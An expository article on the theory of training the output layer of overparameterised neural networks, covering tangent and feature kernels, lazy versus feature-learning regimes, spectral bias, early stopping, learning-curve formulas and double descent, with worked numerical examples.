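# Output-Layer Training and Feature Learning in Overparameterised Neural Networks: Spectra, Alignment and Generalisation

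## The output layer, its features and two kinds of kernel

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple arithmetic. It contains adjustable numbers, called weights, which are learned from examples during training. The layers before the last turn an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into a list of numbers called the network's features for that input. The last layer, called the output layer, is the simplest in most networks. It multiplies each feature by its own weight and adds up the results to give a prediction. The output layer is also known as the readout or the head and, in language models, as the unembedding.

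Training the output layer alone amounts to linear regression, which statisticians understand very well. But training a full network also changes the features, and the gradient that changes them passes through the output weights. Since about 2018, theorists have studied when the features change, how they develop together with the output weights if so, and how either outcome affects predictions on new data.

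### Network, loss and training

Much of the theory starts from a two-layer network. The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the m hidden units has its own hidden weights wⱼ, also d numbers, and computes one feature:

φⱼ(x) = σ(wⱼ·x)

The dot is the inner product (multiply two lists entry by entry and add up), and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number m is the network's width. The output layer then combines the features with output weights a:

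f(x) = a·φ(x) = a₁φ₁(x) + … + aₘφₘ(x)

For n training examples, the features form an n × m matrix Φ, and the predictions are Φa. The hidden weights form a matrix W with one row per unit.

Each training example xᵢ has a target yᵢ. The residual rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is the part of the target that the network has not yet fitted, and the squared loss is half the sum of the squared residuals. For classification with labels +1 and −1, the usual choice is the logistic loss, the sum of log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))), which keeps falling as correct predictions grow more confident but never reaches zero. Either loss may include a ridge penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small.

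Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving all the weights a small step in the direction of steepest decrease. Theorists usually study gradient flow instead, where the weights move continuously with a velocity equal to minus the gradient. Gradient flow approximates gradient descent well when the steps are small enough, as Chizat, Oyallon and Bach note in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018).

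A network is overparameterised when it has far more weights than training examples (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*). Many settings of the weights then fit the training data exactly, so zero training loss is weak evidence that the network will do well on new examples. The measure of interest is the generalisation error, the average loss on new examples from the same source.

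### The tangent kernel in two parts

Suppose every weight follows gradient flow on the squared loss. A single weight θₚ then moves at the rate Σᵢ rᵢ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₚ, so an example counts for more if its residual is large and if its prediction is sensitive to that weight. Adding up the effect of all the weights on the prediction at some input x gives

df(x)/dt = Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) rᵢ, where Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

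The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a measure of their similarity. The NTK measures how much a training step on x′ changes the prediction at x.

The sum over weights falls into two pieces. The derivative of f with respect to an output weight aⱼ is just the feature φⱼ(x). With respect to the hidden weights wⱼ it is aⱼσ′(wⱼ·x)x, where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Hence Θ = K + H, with

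K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′)

H(x, x′) = (x·x′) Σⱼ aⱼ² σ′(wⱼ·x) σ′(wⱼ·x′)

The feature kernel K is the whole tangent kernel if only the output layer trains, and over the training set it is the matrix ΦΦᵀ. H is the hidden layer's contribution to the tangent kernel. Two examples interact through H if their inputs overlap and the same units respond to both, and each unit's contribution is proportional to its squared output weight. While a unit's output weight is zero, the unit adds nothing to H and its hidden weights do not move.

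For a linear network, where σ leaves its input unchanged, *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) gives the same two terms as xᵀWᵀWx′ and |a|²x·x′. The second term weights all input directions equally, whatever the task, so only the first, the feature kernel, can come to weight some more than others.

With ReLU units, the two parts differ even before training. Chizat and colleagues give closed forms for a very wide network with standard normal weights and an output divided by √m. For unit-length inputs at an angle θ, K tends to ((π − θ)cos θ + sin θ)/2π and H to (π − θ)cos θ/2π. Both equal ½ when the inputs coincide. At a right angle, H is zero but K is about 0.16, because ReLU features are never negative and still overlap a little at that angle.

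The tangent kernel of a deeper network can also be split by layer. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) writes it as a sum with one term for each layer's weights and one for each layer's biases (the constants that many networks add before the activation). The infinite-width formula of Jacot and colleagues also has a separate term for the last layer. In *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression*, Qadeer, Engel and colleagues (2023) combine the terms from all the earlier layers into one remainder and study what is lost by dropping it. On test data, regression with the full tangent kernel did only marginally better than regression with the feature kernel, which they call the conjugate kernel, and both did much better than the network from which the kernels were computed. Their analysis covers smooth functions and two-class problems in few dimensions, so the gap between the kernels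 may not stay small on harder data.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Fan and Wang explain in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) that the part of the residual along an eigenvector of Θ shrinks, at each instant, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. This holds even if Θ is changing. If Θ stays constant, the decay is exponential and training fits the large-eigenvalue parts of the target first, which is called spectral bias. The eigenvalues of K are the squares of the singular values of Φ. Singular values are stretch factors for matrices that need not be square. For the logistic loss, the same equation holds with yᵢ/(1 + exp(yᵢf(xᵢ))) in place of rᵢ.

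### A network with two hidden units

In this example, a ReLU network has hidden weights w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1) and output weights a = (1, −1). The training examples are x₁ = (2, 1), with target 2, and x₂ = (1, −1), with target 0. Both units are active on x₁, so its features are (2, 1). Only the first is active on x₂, so its features are (1, 0). The network predicts 1 for both, so the residuals are 1 and −1.

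| Pair of examples | Feature kernel K | Hidden-layer part H | Tangent kernel Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ with x₁ | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| x₁ with x₂ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| x₂ with x₂ | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying each matrix by the residuals gives the rates at which the predictions change. The output layer raises the first prediction at rate 3 and the second at rate 1, although the second should fall. The second rises because the two examples share a feature. The hidden layer contributes 9 and −1, so in total the first prediction rises at rate 12 and the second momentarily does not change.

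The eigenvalues of K are about 5.83 and 0.17, and those of Θ are about 15.7 and 2.3, so training both layers speeds up the slow direction roughly thirteenfold. Doubling the output weights would quadruple every entry of H and leave K unchanged.

Training only the output layer could still fit both targets here, with a = (0, 2), but the features would never change. When both layers train, the features start changing immediately. The first unit's response to x₁ grows at rate 4 and the second unit's shrinks at rate 5, so the top-left entry of K, now 5, starts to rise at rate 6.

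### The kernel regime and the feature-learning regime

In the kernel regime, Θ barely changes during training, so K and H barely change either. The network then behaves like its linearisation, which keeps only the first-order effect of changing each weight from its starting value. This model is linear in the weights, and its fixed features are the starting derivatives ∂f/∂θₚ. In the feature-learning regime, the output layer's features, and K with them, change by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows.

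If only the output layer trains, H drops out and K cannot change, so the network is exactly in the kernel regime at any width. When all layers train, H can account for much of the fitting even though K hardly changes. Jacot and colleagues observe that individual activations move less as width grows, but their collective effect remains. If each output weight has size about 1/√m, and each feature shifts by about 1/√m in the direction that improves the prediction given the sign of its output weight, then each shift changes the prediction by about 1/m, and the m shifts together change it by order one.

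*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) proves that, with tanh or a smoothed ReLU as the activation function, every infinite-width limit that is stable and learns anything falls into exactly one of the two regimes. The theorem covers a broad family of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width, and training times that do not grow with width. Yang and Hu also give an exception, which the split explains. In a linear network where only the hidden layer trains, Θ is |a|²x·x′ and a is frozen, so the kernel is constant even though the features change.

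At finite width the difference is one of degree, and authors set different thresholds for feature learning. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call the definition "much debated" and say the agreed minimum is that hidden activations on a given input change from their initial values. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) requires task-specific, low-dimensional representations to emerge, which is a much stronger condition than a change in the kernel. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) uses a weaker condition, defining features over neurons in aggregate so that they evolve even when single activations do not.

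A linear probe is a more practical test. One freezes the features, discards the output layer and fits a new linear classifier to see how well it can predict from those features. Yang and Hu point out that the result depends only on the feature kernel K. Rotating all the feature vectors together changes the features but not K, and rotating the probe's weights in the same way keeps their norm and its predictions the same. So if K has not changed since initialisation, the earlier training has not improved the probe's result.

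### Where the kernel picture came from

The idea of training only an output layer goes back at least to 2007, when Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed drawing the hidden weights at random and keeping them fixed, to approximate a kernel method with less computation. In 2018 Jacot and colleagues proved a similar result for networks in which all layers train. Under a suitable scaling, the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network is fixed at the start and stays constant, which made very large networks mathematically tractable. In a paper posted that December and expanded in 2019, Chizat and colleagues argued that almost any differentiable model, not just a neural network, behaves like its linearisation if its output is close to zero at the start and is multiplied by a large enough constant. They named this lazy training. The name for the opposite regime, "rich", comes from *Kernel and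 Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* by Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020).

Chizat and colleagues also doubted that laziness explains the success of practical networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a widened VGG-11 image network reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training but 61.7% in the lazy regime, below the 84.2% reported for a random-features method. The lazy network also classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, so much of the gap comes from its failure to fit the training data. However, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found that fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better when their features changed.

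### Three meanings of "alignment"

The word "alignment" turns up throughout this literature for three different relations, and results about one of them need not hold for another.

Target alignment is high when most of the target vector y lies along a kernel's leading eigenvectors. Atanasov and colleagues measure it as yᵀKy/(‖K‖|y|²), where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. They use the tangent kernel, but K can be any kernel matrix. In the two-unit network, the targets (2, 0) have an alignment of 0.86 with the feature kernel. Targets of (0, 2) would have an alignment of 0.17, and training the output layer alone would take much longer to fit them.

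Layer alignment compares the output weights with the hidden weights, without using the targets. In *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, Xu and Ziyin (2024) study a linear network whose inputs all lie along one line, so that each hidden unit has a single effective weight. They measure alignment by the cosine of the angle between the vector of these weights and the output weights. In the two-unit example, the hidden weights map x₁ to (2, 1), and the cosine between that vector and a is 0.32. Output weights of the same length pointing along (2, 1) would give a prediction of about 3.2 instead of 1. In Xu and Ziyin's model, the cosine tends to zero as width grows if and only if the network is in the kernel regime. A lazy network on an easy task can therefore have high target alignment and almost no layer alignment.

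Class-mean alignment applies to classification with several classes, where the output layer has one weight vector per class. The output weights are aligned in this sense when each class's weight vector points along that class's average feature vector, measured from the overall average. Late in training, classifiers often approach a state called neural collapse. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) describes this as a state in which the features have low rank and the class averages form a regular simplex, which generalises an equilateral triangle to higher dimensions. Collapsed features also place the training labels along the leading eigenvectors of the feature kernel, so the same networks tend to have high target alignment on the training data, although the formula for target alignment doesn't include the output weights.

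## Training the output layer on fixed features

When the hidden weights are frozen, the network is linear in its output weights, and gradient flow has an exact solution that splits into independent directions.

### One equation for each direction

Gradient flow on the squared loss, ½|y − Φa|², changes the output weights at the rate

da/dt = Φᵀr = Σᵢ rᵢφ(xᵢ)

Since r = y − Φa, the residual follows

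dr/dt = −ΦΦᵀr = −Kr

The singular value decomposition, Φ = Σᵢ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, separates these equations. The uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per training example, and the vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per feature. Moving the output weights one unit along vᵢ changes the predictions by sᵢ along uᵢ and has no other effect on the training set. If training starts from a(0) = 0, the solution is

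uᵢ·r(t) = (uᵢ·y) exp(−sᵢ²t)

vᵢ·a(t) = ((uᵢ·y)/sᵢ)(1 − exp(−sᵢ²t))

The rate contains sᵢ² because a small sᵢ both shrinks the gradient along vᵢ, so the weight moves slowly, and reduces how much each unit of that movement changes the predictions.

Suppose that there are three directions, with sᵢ² = 10, 1 and 0.1, and that the target has a component of 1 along each.

| sᵢ² | Fraction fitted at t = 1 | Weight at t = 1 | Fraction fitted at t = 10 | Weight at t = 10 | Final weight |
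|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 2.00 | 3.16 |

The weight on the weakest direction grows most slowly at first but ends up the largest. By t = 1, training has removed about two thirds of the loss, and the squared length of a is 0.59. Removing the last third raises the squared length to 11.1, of which the weakest direction contributes 10.

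The two-unit network from the previous section behaves the same way if only its output weights train and they start at zero. Its slow direction, with eigenvalue 0.17, accounts for 15% of the target's squared length but 85% of the final weights' squared length.

In practice, training takes discrete steps. After k steps of size η, gradient descent has fitted the fraction 1 − (1 − ηsᵢ²)ᵏ along uᵢ, and it diverges if η exceeds 2/s₁², where s₁ is the largest singular value. The strongest direction therefore limits the step size, while the weakest determines how many steps a full fit takes. In the example, gradient descent with η = 0.1 fits the strongest direction at once but needs about 460 steps to fit 99% of the weakest.

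### The minimum-norm limit

As t grows, the weight along each vᵢ tends to (uᵢ·y)/sᵢ. If K has no zero eigenvalues, the network with the limiting weight vector a fits every target exactly. An overparameterised model has many other exact fits, each of the form a + z with Φz = 0, so z is perpendicular to the feature vector of every training example. Gradient flow from zero only adds multiples of these feature vectors, so a is a linear combination of them and is also perpendicular to z. The squared length of a + z is therefore |a|² + |z|², which makes a the shortest exact fit. Gradient flow's selection of this fit is an implicit bias, because nothing in the loss favours short weight vectors.

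If a = Σᵢ cᵢφ(xᵢ), the prediction at a new input is f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢK(x, xᵢ), a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. At the end of training, the coefficients are c = K⁻¹y.

When a(0) is nonzero, gradient descent converges to the exact fit closest to it. Jin and Montúfar (2020) use this property in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* to work out which smooth curves wide networks fit. The part of a(0) perpendicular to the training features never changes, and it affects predictions on new inputs but not on the training data. Theorists often remove this effect by training the difference of two identical copies of a network. The output then starts at exactly zero, and with suitable scaling the tangent kernel is the same as for a single copy. The convergence result is specific to the squared loss. With the logistic loss, the weights grow without bound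 whenever the features can separate the classes.

### Early stopping as a filter

Stopping gradient flow at time t multiplies the target's component along uᵢ by 1 − exp(−sᵢ²t). Ridge regression, which minimises |y − Φa|² + λ|a|², multiplies it by sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ). If λ = 1/t, both factors are close to 1 when sᵢ²t is large and close to sᵢ²t when it is small. In the example, ridge regression with λ = 1 fits fractions 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09 of the three components, compared with 1.00, 0.63 and 0.10 for gradient flow stopped at t = 1.

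*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) points out that no choice of λ makes ridge regression and early stopping agree in every direction. But it shows that the stopped solution exactly minimises a squared loss with a separate penalty for each direction. In the notation used here, the penalty on (vᵢ·a)² is sᵢ²/(exp(sᵢ²t) − 1). At t = 1 this is 0.0005, 0.58 and 0.95 for the three directions, from strongest to weakest. Early stopping is therefore close to a ridge penalty of 1/t on weak directions and barely penalises strong ones.

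Noise in the targets makes this filtering useful. Suppose that y = Φa* plus independent noise of variance σ² on each example. The expected squared error of the weight along vᵢ is then

(vᵢ·a*)² exp(−2sᵢ²t) + (σ²/sᵢ²)(1 − exp(−sᵢ²t))²

As training proceeds, the first term (signal not yet learned) shrinks and the second (fitted noise) grows. For the weakest direction in the example, the noise term is 0.09σ² at t = 1 and 10σ² at the end of training, whereas for the strongest it never exceeds 0.1σ². Fitting the weakest direction completely is better than leaving its weight at zero only if its true squared weight is more than 10σ². The effect of weight errors on predictions for new inputs depends on the feature spectrum, discussed in the next section.

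Ali and colleagues prove that, for any feature matrix and at every time t, the total squared error in the weights under gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. They prove the same bound for predictions on new inputs, but only on average over true weight vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction. When t and λ are each chosen to minimise this average error, gradient flow's error is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression. Stopping training at a well-chosen time can therefore replace the ridge penalty with little loss of accuracy.

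### Spectral bias when all layers train

When all layers are trained, the same exponential decay is only approximate, because the tangent kernel changes slightly during training at any finite width. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, bound the error of this approximation for a two-layer ReLU network. Their result uses the kernel's eigenfunctions, which take the place of eigenvectors when the inputs form a continuous distribution instead of a finite list. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue in a leading group, then after T steps the part of the training residual along that group's eigenfunctions is at most 2(1 − λ)ᵀ times its original size, plus a small error ε.

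The theorem makes no assumption about the target, but it requires enough examples and units, and more of both for smaller eigenvalues. A network too narrow to fit all its training data can still learn the leading components.

When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, polynomials that generalise the sines and cosines on a circle. The eigenvalue for degree k falls off as k^(−d) when k is much larger than the input dimension d. It is zero for odd degrees from 3 upwards if the network has no biases, so the kernel dynamics never learn those components. The data also limit what can be learned, because n examples cannot determine more than n independent components. In ten dimensions there are 10 independent harmonics of degree 1, 54 of degree 2 and 660 of degree 4.

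Cao and colleagues trained networks of 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 examples in ten dimensions, using a target with one component each of degrees 1, 2 and 4. The residual error on these components vanished in order of degree, even when the higher-degree components were larger. The same order held for three non-uniform input distributions, although the harmonics are not exact eigenfunctions for these.

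These results concern the residual at the training points, so a network could fit smooth components there but behave differently between them. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, rule this out early in training. They show that the network's error over the whole input distribution stays close to the error under ideal kernel dynamics, with infinite width and unlimited data, up to a chosen stopping time T. This requires a width at least of order T⁴/ε² and a number of examples at least of order T²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For a fixed T, the width therefore needs to grow only in proportion to the number of examples, whereas earlier proofs typically required it to grow as a higher power of that number. The theorem covers deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with smooth activation functions, but not ReLU.

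The approximation is best along the leading eigenfunctions. Bowman and Montúfar's guarantee that the network has learned every component with an eigenvalue of at least σ requires a number of examples proportional to σ^(−6) and a width proportional to σ^(−8). Reducing σ tenfold multiplies the required number of examples by a million. These conditions are sufficient, but actual networks may need far fewer examples and far less width. Bowman and Montúfar also say that the kernel can adapt to the target later in training, which their theory does not cover.

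### The circle as a test case

Each of these approximations can be studied separately on the unit circle. When the inputs are evenly spread, the tangent kernel depends only on the angle between two points, so its eigenfunctions are sines and cosines. Since d = 2 here, the k^(−d) law means that doubling a component's frequency roughly quadruples the time it takes to learn. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) notes that a deeper network in the kernel regime still does not favour higher frequencies. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) predicts a stronger bias towards low frequencies with smooth activation functions than with ReLU.

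In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Kalvankar (2026) compares the ideal circle with shallow ReLU networks of finite width trained on finite samples. Kalvankar first keeps the kernel fixed and finds that sampling n points at random changes its action on a fixed number of low frequencies by an amount of order 1/√n. Part of this change is systematic, because an eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − 1/n)λ + Θ₀/n on average, where Θ₀ is the kernel's value for a point paired with itself. The Θ₀/n term has little effect at low frequencies but can exceed the original eigenvalue at high ones.

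Finite width adds an error of order 1/√m, because the starting kernel averages m independent contributions, one from each hidden unit. Quadrupling the width halves this error, just as quadrupling the sample size halves the sampling error, and neither error changes the results qualitatively.

The fixed-kernel description no longer holds once the kernel changes during training. Kalvankar found that in narrow networks, the changing kernel reached a lower loss than the fixed one by strengthening its lowest-frequency components. Its eigenfunctions did not move closer to the sines and cosines. Feature learning here reinforced the preference for low frequencies, but results on the circle alone cannot show whether this would happen for other targets and inputs. Kalvankar names a formal theory of the changing kernel as the main open problem.

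### When the output layer stands in for the whole network

In some very wide shallow networks, training every layer gives almost the same function as training the output layer alone. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, prove this for ReLU networks with inputs of length one. The hidden weights start as random unit vectors, and each output weight starts at +β or −β. The authors compare gradient flow on all the weights with gradient flow on the output weights only, from the same starting point. At any time and any input, the two predictions differ by at most a constant times

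(1/λ)(1/√m + β + √m β³)

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature kernel in the limit of infinite width, divided by n. The difference vanishes as the width grows if β shrinks faster than m^(−1/6). The common choice β = 1/√m satisfies this and gives a difference of order 1/√m.

The two parts of the tangent kernel explain the result. With these starting weights, the output layer's part, K(x, x), is about m/(2d) and the hidden layer's part, H(x, x), is about mβ²/2, so the ratio of H to K is dβ². For d = 100, m = 10,000 and β = 1/√m, that ratio is 1%. K also grows in proportion to the width m, so the output layer fits the data before the hidden weights have moved far.

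The proof requires a width of at least order n²/λ⁴. Since λ is at most 1/n, this means at least n⁶, or 10¹⁸ units for 1,000 examples. Much smaller networks can show the same behaviour on easy problems. Jin and Montúfar trained all the weights of networks with widths such as 10, 160 and 2,560 units on regression problems with one or two inputs. The distance between the trained function and the infinite-width limit of output-layer training shrank roughly as 1/√m, as their version of the theorem predicts.

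The equivalence depends on how the network is scaled. Jacot and colleagues initialise the output weights at order one and multiply the output by a fixed factor of 1/√m. K and H are then of similar size at any width, as in the closed forms given earlier. Jin and Montúfar confirm that the equivalence fails in this case.

Where the equivalence holds, the wide network has the same limits as a model with fixed features. E and colleagues consider all the functions that two-layer networks can represent with moderate output weights when the hidden weights can be chosen freely. Output-layer training only adds combinations of the n functions K(x, xᵢ) to the starting function, and the random hidden weights fix these functions before training begins. For the worst target in the class, the error is therefore at least of order 1/(d(n + 1)^(1/d)), no matter when training stops. Halving this bound takes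 about 2ᵈ times as many examples, which is about a million times as many for d = 20 input dimensions. An estimator that also fits the hidden weights, under an explicit penalty, has an error of order 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, so roughly four times as many examples are enough to halve it. Early stopping can still give a small error when the target suits the random features.

In deep networks, training only the output layer no longer approximates training the whole network, even with the scaling that works for shallow ones. Jin and Montúfar state this without fully explaining it, but the sizes of the gradients may explain why. A weight matrix between two hidden layers of width m contributes to Θ(x, x) the sum of the squared activations entering it, multiplied by the sum of the squared sensitivities of the output to the units it feeds. With output weights of size 1/√m, the first sum is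 of order m and the second is of order one, so the contribution is of order m, the same as K. In a shallow network, the first sum is replaced by |x|², which does not grow with width. Each additional hidden layer therefore contributes to the tangent kernel on the same scale as the output layer, however wide the network is. A very wide deep network can still behave like its linearisation, but its kernel is then the full Θ.

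## When fixed features generalise: the spectrum and the target

The error on new inputs depends on the fitted function's values between the training examples. For fixed features, a short formula predicts this error from the kernel's eigenvalues, the target's components along the kernel's eigenfunctions, the noise level and the number of examples.

### The learning-curve formula

Suppose that the inputs come independently from some distribution. An eigenfunction eᵢ of the kernel satisfies

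average over x′ of K(x, x′)eᵢ(x′) = λᵢeᵢ(x)

The number λᵢ is a population eigenvalue: it belongs to the whole distribution, whereas the eigenvalues sᵢ² of the n × n kernel matrix depend on the sample. For large eigenvalues, sᵢ²/n is close to λᵢ. The eigenfunctions are uncorrelated, and each has a mean square of 1. The target is Σᵢvᵢeᵢ(x), where vᵢ is now a number, not a singular vector, and vᵢ² is the target's power in eᵢ. The training labels add noise of variance σ². The ridge penalty is now δ|a|², and δ = 0 gives the minimum-norm exact fit. The formula is then

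n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ, which determines κ

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

test error = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) × [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²]

The test error is a mean squared error, averaged over training sets. It includes the noise in the test labels, so even a perfect prediction has an error of σ².

Peter Sollich derived a version of this result in 2001. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derives it using a method from statistical physics and applies it to wide networks. The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the feature kernel if only the output layer of an infinitely wide network is trained, and of the tangent kernel if all layers are trained in the kernel regime. The notation above follows *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021), which calls Lᵢ the learnability of eigenfunction i.

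Averaged over training sets, the fitted function's coefficient on eᵢ is Lᵢvᵢ, so Lᵢ is the fraction of the target's eᵢ component that regression recovers. Lᵢ has the same form as the ridge filter in the previous section, with nκ in place of the ridge. When the kernel has more nonzero eigenvalues than there are examples, κ is positive even if δ is zero, so a shortage of data shrinks the components much as a penalty would.

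Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that, without a ridge, the learnabilities add up to exactly n for any kernel and any finite training set. This is because kernel regression projects the target onto the n-dimensional space spanned by the functions K(x, xᵢ). Raising one eigenvalue therefore makes its eigenfunction more learnable at the expense of the others, so no kernel suits every target.

The term in square brackets is the error of the average prediction, plus the noise. Predictions from individual training sets scatter around that average, and the fitted coefficient of eᵢ has a variance of Lᵢ²/n times the test error. Adding up these variances gives

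test error = bracket + test error × ΣLᵢ²/n

and solving for the test error produces the factor n/(n − ΣLᵢ²). If the labels are pure noise of variance 1, the test error equals this factor, so it measures how much the fit amplifies noise.

The result for the sum of the learnabilities is a theorem, but these derivations of the error formula are not rigorous. They treat the values of the eigenfunctions at a random input as independent Gaussian variables. This is only an approximation, because a single input determines all the values. On the circle, for instance, the sine of an angle fixes its cosine up to sign. The justification is that many properties of large random matrices depend only on the means and variances of their entries. The formula also assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

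### Ten strong directions and a long tail

The table is for a kernel with 10 eigenvalues of 1 and 990 of 0.001, with no ridge and no noise. The last two columns give the error for a target of unit power that lies entirely in the top group or entirely in the tail.

| Examples n | κ | L, top group | L, tail | Noise factor | Error, top-group target | Error, tail target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
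| 10 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.003 | 2.15 | 0.16 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.091 | 1.22 | 0.0001 | 1.01 |
| 900 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 10.0 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.10 |

With 100 examples, the same kernel's error is about 8,000 times as large on the tail target as on the other. The tail error is slightly above 1, the error from predicting zero everywhere, and with 10 examples it is above 2. Simon, Dickens and colleagues show that the first few examples increase the error on eᵢ whenever λᵢ is below Σλⱼ²/(2(Σλⱼ + δ)), which is 0.455 here. A combination of strong functions can fit a few examples of a tail function equally well, and regression gives the strong functions more weight.

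Canatar and colleagues summarise a target by its cumulative power, which is the share of its power in the first k eigenfunctions, as a function of k. This is a population version of target alignment. If two targets share the same kernel and input distribution and there is no noise, the target with higher cumulative power at every k has lower error relative to its total power at every sample size.

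### When fitting the noise does little harm

At n = 100, the fit in the example matches every training label exactly, including the noise. Yet noise of variance σ² adds only 1.22σ² to the test error, of which σ² is unavoidable. The tail keeps the excess small. Each of its eigenvalues is much smaller than κ, and they sum to 0.99, so the tail contributes approximately 0.99/κ to the equation for κ, about the same as a ridge of 0.99 would. The tail therefore acts as a built-in ridge penalty on the ten strong directions. It also absorbs most of the noise, in 990 small coefficients that have little effect on predictions at new inputs.

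An explicit ridge of 1 would lower the noise factor to 1.13 but raise the noiseless error on the top-group target from 0.0001 to 0.0005. The ridge therefore reduces the total error only if σ² exceeds about 0.004. At n = 900, by contrast, the tail has little capacity left and the fit amplifies noise tenfold.

For large samples, the effect of overfitting noisy data depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three cases as n grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the test error approaches the best possible value, tempered if it settles at a higher finite value, and catastrophic if it diverges. When λᵢ is proportional to i^(−α), regression without a ridge is tempered, and its excess error tends to (α − 1)σ². Benign overfitting requires a particular, slower decay, which Bartlett and colleagues identified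 in 2020. Overfitting with a Gaussian kernel is catastrophic because the eigenvalues decay very fast.

The tangent kernels of fully connected ReLU networks are tempered, although their excess error shrinks roughly as 1/d with the input dimension d. Mallinar and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks, where a wide residual network that fitted CIFAR-10 with some labels flipped kept an error that more data did not remove. Many proofs of benign overfitting do not contradict this because they let the dimension grow with the sample size.

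On some tasks a ridge is actually harmful. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, consider eigenvalues that fall as i^(−α) and target powers that fall as i^(−β). For large n, fitting the labels exactly is optimal if and only if

relative noise ≤ (β − α)/(α(α − 1))

Relative noise is σ² divided by the test error that would remain without noise or ridge. For example, the limit is two thirds when α = 1.5 and β = 2. Convolutional tangent kernels reached their best test error on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 only when training error was nearly zero. Adding label noise made some regularisation useful, as the condition predicts.

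### Double descent as the width grows

So far the kernel has been a given. A random-feature model approximates a kernel with m hidden units whose weights are random and frozen, so the draw of the units adds a second source of error. Simon, Karkada and colleagues extend the formula to finite m with a second unknown, γ:

n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ) + δ/κ

m = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ) + mκ/γ

Each learnability Lᵢ is now λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ), and their sum cannot exceed the smaller of n and m. Without a ridge, the noise factor in the error formula simplifies to n/(n − m) when m is below n. When m is above n, it is the infinite-width factor n/(n − q) multiplied by (m − q)/(m − n), where q = ΣLᵢ². Both expressions diverge at m = n.

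The next table applies this to random features whose infinite-width kernel has the same spectrum as the earlier example, again with n = 100 and no ridge.

| Width m | Noise factor | Error, noiseless top-group target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite |
| 110 | 11 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 2.2 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.0012 |
| infinite | 1.2 | 0.0001 |

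The error falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern called double descent. It needs no label noise, because the part of the target that the features miss acts as noise. Below the peak, the model has too few weights to fit every label, so it averages over them. At m = n exactly one set of output weights fits the data, and it may have to be enormous, since some combinations of features barely vary over the training set. Wider models have many exact fits, and gradient descent from zero selects the shortest. (A similar rise and fall can occur over training time, for reasons that the section on grokking discusses.)

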